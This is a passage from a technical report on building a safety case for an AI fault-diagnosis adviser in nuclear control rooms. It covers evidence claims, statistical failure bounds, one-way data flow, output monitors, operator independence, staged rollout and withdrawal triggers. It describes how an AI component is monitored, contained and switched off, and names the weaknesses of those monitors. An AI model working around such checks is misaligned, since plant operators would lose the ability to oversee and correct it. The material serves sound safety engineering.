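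Crews also need regular practice without the model. Bainbridge (1983) argued that an operator who takes over from automation needs more skill than average, because something has probably gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions. A crew that has used the model for every routine disturbance would have little practice searching the 82 procedures itself. Instructors can include a few unaided scenarios and an occasional wrong diagnosis from the model in each year's training. If crews become slower in the unaided scenarios or miss more of the wrong diagnoses, the plant should revise the training and repeat the break-even calculation.

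## Building the safety case and deciding on use

The tests described so far produce separate results, such as an error rate on sealed runs and the share of crews that reject a wrong diagnosis. A safety case uses them as evidence in a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a diagnosis model, the case has to cover the display, the crew and the plant as well as the network. Adelard considers it very unlikely that anyone can build enough confidence in an AI component on its own.

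### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, and evidence is a record that is relevant to it. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose a developer claims that a model misdiagnoses at most 1% of tube leaks within a listed range of sizes. The evidence is a report of three errors in 915 sealed runs. The argument is that those runs are a fair sample of the listed range because someone outside the development team drew them from it at random.

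A defeater is a finding that would leave the claim without support. It can contradict the claim, as 30 errors in a new batch of runs would. It can discredit the evidence, for example if some of the sealed runs turn up in the training data. Or it can break the argument, for example if the script used only ten leak sizes and the runs were not a random sample. As with the acceptance criteria, the plant should write down the defeaters before testing starts.

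### A compact case for an advisory model

The top claim of this worked case is that, within its stated use, the model does not raise the risk of a harmful operator action compared with the same crews in the same plant without it. Harmful actions include correct steps taken too late. The claim should hold separately for each serious event, because better handling of many minor faults could otherwise hide worse handling of tube leaks.

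Six claims support the top one:

| Claim | Main evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Data: the training and test runs represent the faults and plant states in the statement of use | Table of all runs, comparison with operating records, shortcut experiments | Swapping an irrelevant signal changes diagnoses, or healthy readings fall outside the training range |
| Accuracy: errors stay below the agreed limit for each event | Sealed runs, a second simulator, replays of plant events | One event exceeds its limit, or test runs appear in the training data |
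| Abstention: the model withholds a diagnosis for nearly all unlisted events and badly faulty inputs | Tests with unlisted events and damaged signals, using a threshold fixed beforehand | The model confidently names a harmful procedure for an unlisted event |
| Crew performance: crews take harmful actions no more often with the model than without it | Simulator trials with right, wrong, late and missing advice | Crews follow wrong advice more often than the break-even calculation allows |
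| Independence: no failure of the model can disable or delay an alarm, control or protection system | Network design, tests with the model crashed or sending nonsense | Anyone finds a route by which the model can write to a plant system |
| Change control: the version in service is the one that passed the tests, and the plant still matches those tests | Version records, drift monitoring, reviews of plant changes | The weights and thresholds come from different versions, or nobody assessed a plant modification |

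These claims depend on each other. If the data claim fails, the accuracy figure no longer applies to the plant, however many runs were used to calculate it. The data claim is the weakest part of the case for a model like the running example, because Adelard expects it to be hard to build confidence in a model trained only on simulated data. Weak accuracy can be less damaging if crews reliably reject wrong advice, but the safety case then depends more on the crew trial.

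The top claim also leaves out the reason for installing the model. Adelard points out that keeping a system's output within safe limits is not enough to meet the UK duty to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable, because a random number generator could do that too. The plant therefore also needs evidence that the model helps crews more than a conventional program would.

### AMLAS and the UK's two-part approach

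The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learned component. York first published it in 2021, and a case should state which version it follows. It has six stages:

1. Describe the system, its surroundings and the safety requirements on the component.
2. Turn these requirements into measurable targets, such as the largest acceptable share of tube leaks labelled normal.
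3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and record the reasons for each design choice.
5. Verify the model on data that its developers have not used.
6. Integrate it into the system, test it there and plan how to monitor it.

Each stage comes with a template argument, which the developer fills in with the project's claims and evidence. The method suits the claims on data and accuracy well. But it starts from safety requirements already derived for the whole system, so the plant first has to analyse the hazards of the control room. Crew performance and independence also need separate arguments.

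The UK's policy for computer-based safety systems has two parts. Production excellence means demonstrating good practice at every step, from the specification to the commissioned system. Independent confidence building means that people outside the project thoroughly assess whether the finished system is fit for purpose. ONR's guide to such systems is TAG 46. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) cites Issue 7 of the guide, from December 2023, and developers should check for a later issue.

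Adelard expects AI systems to follow the same approach but finds that both parts are harder to apply to them. Good practice for developing AI is unsettled, and following it removes fewer faults than in ordinary software because nobody designs the individual weights. Independent reviewers can analyse the surrounding code, for instance to prove that it will not crash, but they can do little with the trained network except test it from the outside.

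Both parts are still useful for a diagnosis model. The table of runs, the training records and the conventional software for the display belong under production excellence. Sealed runs, a second simulator and crew trials belong under independent confidence building, provided a separate team prepares them. If the developer's scripts generate the sealed runs, a mistake in those scripts can affect both parts. The route map suggests replacing the two parts with more detailed claims, arguments and evidence, but this is a proposal for research, not current policy.

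UK regulators have tried out safety cases for AI in two regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators and companies discuss a proposed technology before wider deployment. According to ONR's *End of project dissemination event for AI regulatory sandboxing pilot* (2023), the pilot covered a robotically operated glovebox and the use of AI to support or challenge claims about structural integrity. The final report, ONR and Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*, includes a mock safety, security and environment case.

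The later, seven-month sandbox covered weld radiographs and nuclear waste. ONR held a session on AMLAS as an example from another industry, but framed the mock cases around three claims of its own: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them initially, and it will meet them in the future.

One of the waste projects shows how a safety case can succeed with a mediocre model. Its AI component detects about 80% of the waste items it is meant to pick out. A separate gamma detector, which uses no AI, then checks the radioactivity of the identified items. The project aims to match the existing manual process, which sends no items to the wrong place.

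The mock cases show that regulators and companies can use the familiar structure to discuss AI. Neither sandbox covered advice to a control room crew, so the mock cases are not evidence that a case for a diagnosis model would succeed. ONR plans to review the later project's progress after a year.

### The dispute over failure probability

In 2024, the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC said they knew of no method for quantifying an AI component's failure probability. They added that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of safety. These statements seem to conflict with acceptance criteria that limit a model's error rate to 1%.

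Such criteria come from statistical testing, which engineers also use for conventional software. A tester can calculate an upper bound from random cases, as in the accuracy test, without understanding how the system works. The bound rests on four assumptions:

- the cases have the same mix of events, fault sizes and plant states as real use
- the cases are independent
- the correct answer to each case is known
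- neither the system nor its conditions of use will change

One of Adelard's objections to relying on tests is that a network's output can change erratically between two similar inputs, so success on both does not prove that the network handles the inputs between them correctly. This objection is strong against testing a few selected points but weaker against random sampling, which estimates how often errors occur rather than where. Adelard also notes that a person often has to decide the correct answer for each test, though this is rarely necessary with simulated runs.

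The first assumption in the list is the hardest to justify, because nobody knows the true mix of rare events or how closely the simulator reproduces them. A bound calculated from sealed runs may therefore not hold in the plant.

Later research has refined the calculation without removing this problem. One approach divides the possible inputs into regions and estimates the failure probability as

*P* = Σᵢ *q*ᵢ*e*ᵢ

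where *q*ᵢ is the share of real cases in region *i* and *e*ᵢ is the model's error rate there. In an invented example, the model misdiagnoses 2% of small tube leaks and 0.1% of large ones. If 90% of real leaks are small, the overall rate is 1.81%, whereas a test with equal numbers of each would give 1.05%. The method has to assume that the shares are right and that no region is missing. An unlisted fault is a missing region.

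Bayesian methods combine test results with what reviewers believed beforehand. Suppose a model's error rate must be either 0.1% or 2%, and reviewers consider both equally likely. After 200 runs without an error, they should be 98% sure of the lower rate. If they had started with only 10% confidence in it, they would end at 84%. These methods can reach a conclusion with fewer tests, but they depend on the starting beliefs being justified, which is difficult to show for a new kind of model.

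The route map also cites research on how doubt affects a safety argument. If reviewers are 95% sure that a model is wrong in at most 1% of cases, there is a 5% chance that its error rate is higher, perhaps much higher. If the model were always wrong in that event, and wrong in 1% of cases otherwise, the expected error rate would be 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.95%. When the doubt is about the simulator itself, more runs on the same simulator cannot remove it.

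The nuclear industry accepts statistical targets for some tasks. In the ONR sandbox, the target for weld inspection was the current industry standard, a 90% probability of detecting a defect that needs action, with 95% confidence. Finding 29 out of 29 such defects would be enough to show this. But the target applies to one step in a larger process, and a radiographer would still review every film on which the AI found such a defect.

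The regulators' statement and statistical testing are therefore compatible if the plant limits how it uses the measured bound. The bound can show that a model is not good enough, and it can support the accuracy claim under stated test conditions. The plant should not use it as a failure probability in its risk calculation, because nobody can yet check the assumptions for rare events. A safety case that depends on the model failing less than once in 10,000 events should not pass.

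### How the architecture limits harm

The three regulators suggest that confidence may have to come from the architecture around the AI, and that limits on its outputs may remove the consequences of unexpected failures. Diagnosis models suit this approach because they can only choose from a fixed list. The running example has 20 possible first-stage outputs. The plant's condition can be normal or fall under any of 82 abnormal procedures, so there are 1,660 combinations of condition and output, only 20 of which are correct.

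Engineers can check what would happen in each of the other 1,640 if the crew followed the wrong procedure. They can rule out many quickly because the first steps are harmless or the entry conditions plainly do not match. The rest are the errors that the architecture and the crew have to catch. Few AI systems can be analyzed this completely, but the analysis does not cover simultaneous faults, and the second stage would need the same analysis.

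The most basic protection is that the conventional alarms, instruments and procedures work without the model. The plant can test this by switching the model off during simulator exercises, including in the middle of an event. The plant loses this protection if the only convenient list of procedures is on the model's display, or if it has removed alarms because the model seemed to make them unnecessary.

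One-way data flow keeps a faulty or compromised model from directly affecting plant systems. A data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction, can carry plant signals to the model and block anything coming back. The model can still affect the plant through the operator, who may act on its advice. The route map generally ranks advisory systems as low risk, but for this reason it warns that one could still pose a high risk if it might mislead operators about critical decisions.

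Simple checks can stop some bad advice before it reaches the operator. Adelard describes three kinds of monitor:

| Monitor | Check for a diagnosis model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Is the plant in a state that the statement of use covers, and do the inputs resemble the training data? | Unfamiliar inputs are hard to recognise, so Adelard advises against relying heavily on this check |
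| Health | Is the model's confidence high and steady? | Confidence comes from the same network that may be wrong, and is not a failure probability |
| Behaviour | Do the named procedure's entry conditions match the current readings? | Different faults can meet the same conditions |

The US gap assessment made similar recommendations. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the assessment's fail-safe design would flag anomalous outputs and inputs very different from the development data, and would stop errors from spreading. In a control room, stopping an error could mean withholding the diagnosis and showing why. All these checks may use the same sensors as the model, so one stuck pressure reading could mislead the model and make the entry conditions appear to match. The plant should count a check as a separate layer only for failures that do not affect both the check and the model.

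Automatic protection is the strongest layer of defense. The systems that shut down the reactor and start emergency cooling should use their own sensors and take no input from the diagnosis. But operators can sometimes override these systems, as the crew did at Three Mile Island. The plant should list every action that weakens automatic protection and require the crew to confirm from instrument readings that the action is appropriate, whatever the model has diagnosed.

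### Whether the operator is an independent barrier

A safety case might count the operator as a barrier against the model's errors. That barrier is independent only if a crew given wrong advice is no more likely to choose the wrong procedure than a crew with no model. Suppose the model is wrong in 1% of events and unaided crews are wrong in 2%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.02% of events, or one in 5,000. If wrong advice instead misleads half the crews, both would be wrong in 0.5% of events, or one in 200, so assuming independence would understate the risk 25-fold.

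There are good reasons to expect the higher figure. The crew sees the AI's advice before deciding, reads many of the same sensors, and may find the same events difficult. The three regulators warn that a complacent operator "is no longer an effective backup to the AI system". The route map adds that some AI failures are plausible enough to pass for correct output, so a plant cannot assume that operators will intervene. It assigns a higher risk to failures that are hard to detect, and a confident diagnosis that mistakes one fault for a similar one is a good example.

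An operator who sees the model's advice should not count as an independent barrier. The safety case can credit crews only with the rate at which they reject wrong advice in trials, and it should use the cautious end of the estimate. If 20 crews each met one realistic wrong diagnosis and all rejected it, up to 14% of crews might still follow such advice. The plant could then claim at most that crews stop about six out of seven wrong diagnoses.

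Changing the order of work can keep the operator's judgement more independent of the AI. Adelard describes an arrangement in which the operator decides first, the AI raises an alert if it disagrees, and the operator makes the final decision. A diagnosis model used this way would save less time, but it could catch a crew's mistake without influencing the crew's first judgement. This independence can still weaken over time, because operators may diagnose less carefully if they expect the model to catch their errors.

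### Evidence required before use

Before any crew uses the model's advice in the plant, the owner should have:

- a statement of use with a list of covered events and plant states
- the table of runs, training records and unfiltered relevance scores
- results on sealed runs that meet the criteria for every listed event
- tests with unlisted events, faulty sensors and simultaneous faults
- an analysis of the harm that each wrong diagnosis could cause
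- results from shadow running and from trials with licensed crews
- tests showing that alarms, controls and protection work when the model fails
- a named person with the authority to switch the model off

A vendor may be reluctant to share training data or performance records. ONR notes that the plant's owner remains legally accountable regardless of the contract's terms, so the owner should secure access to this evidence before buying the model.

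Some gaps should lead to a refusal, while others justify a narrower use:

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Crews cannot diagnose an event in time without the model | Refuse advice on that event |
| The top claim depends on a very low failure probability for the model | Refuse |
| The vendor withholds the data or version records | Refuse |
| The model cannot recognise unlisted events | Allow shadow running only |
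| The tests cover only full power | Switch the display off in other states |
| The crew trial is too small to rule out harm | Show the diagnosis only after the crew has recorded its own |

On the published evidence, the running example would qualify only for shadow running. Its test included no runs of normal operation, it cannot withhold a diagnosis when an event is not on its list, and no crew has used it in a published trial.

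### Staged introduction

A plant can relax the extra controls that ONR suggests for early operation where experience shows that they are unnecessary. For a diagnosis model, the stages could be:

| Stage | What crews see | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Nothing | The false-alarm rate is within its limit and all misdiagnoses have been reviewed |
| Training simulator | Advice, including planted errors | Crews meet the limit for following wrong advice |
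| Second opinion | The model's diagnosis after their own | The model corrects more crew errors than it causes |
| First suggestion | Immediate advice on events where a wrong diagnosis does little harm | Crews still perform as well without the model as they did before |
| Longer list | Immediate advice on more events | Each added event passes the same tests |

A single plant may have too few abnormal events to judge the later stages from operation alone, so most of the evidence would come from simulator training or from results pooled across plants.

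Progress through the stages is likely to be slow. In April 2024, ONR wrote that nobody had used AI to deliver critical safety or security functions in the UK's civil nuclear sector. The route map places AI systems in control rooms in the last of its three phases, three to ten years away, and the industry early in the first. A non-safety adviser that covers a short list of events could come sooner than a system that the plant's safety depends on.

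### Triggers for withdrawal

The plant should agree on the triggers for withdrawal before the model enters service, while nobody yet depends on it. The display should go off at once if:

- a wrong diagnosis contributes to a harmful action, in the plant or in a realistic exercise
- the installed version does not match the approved one
- someone may have tampered with the model or its data
- a change to the plant affects the model's inputs and nobody has assessed it

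The plant needs numerical limits to catch slower trends. If the model normally gives one false diagnosis every 90 days, the chance of three or more in a given 30-day period is only about 0.5%, so three would be a good reason to suspend the model and investigate. Other limits could apply to the share of events for which the model gives no diagnosis, and to the time crews take in training to find a procedure without the model.

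Withdrawing the model must not create a new hazard. If a withdrawal trigger occurs during an event, the display should show clearly that the model's advice is no longer valid, and the crew should recheck the entry conditions of any procedure they opened because of that advice.
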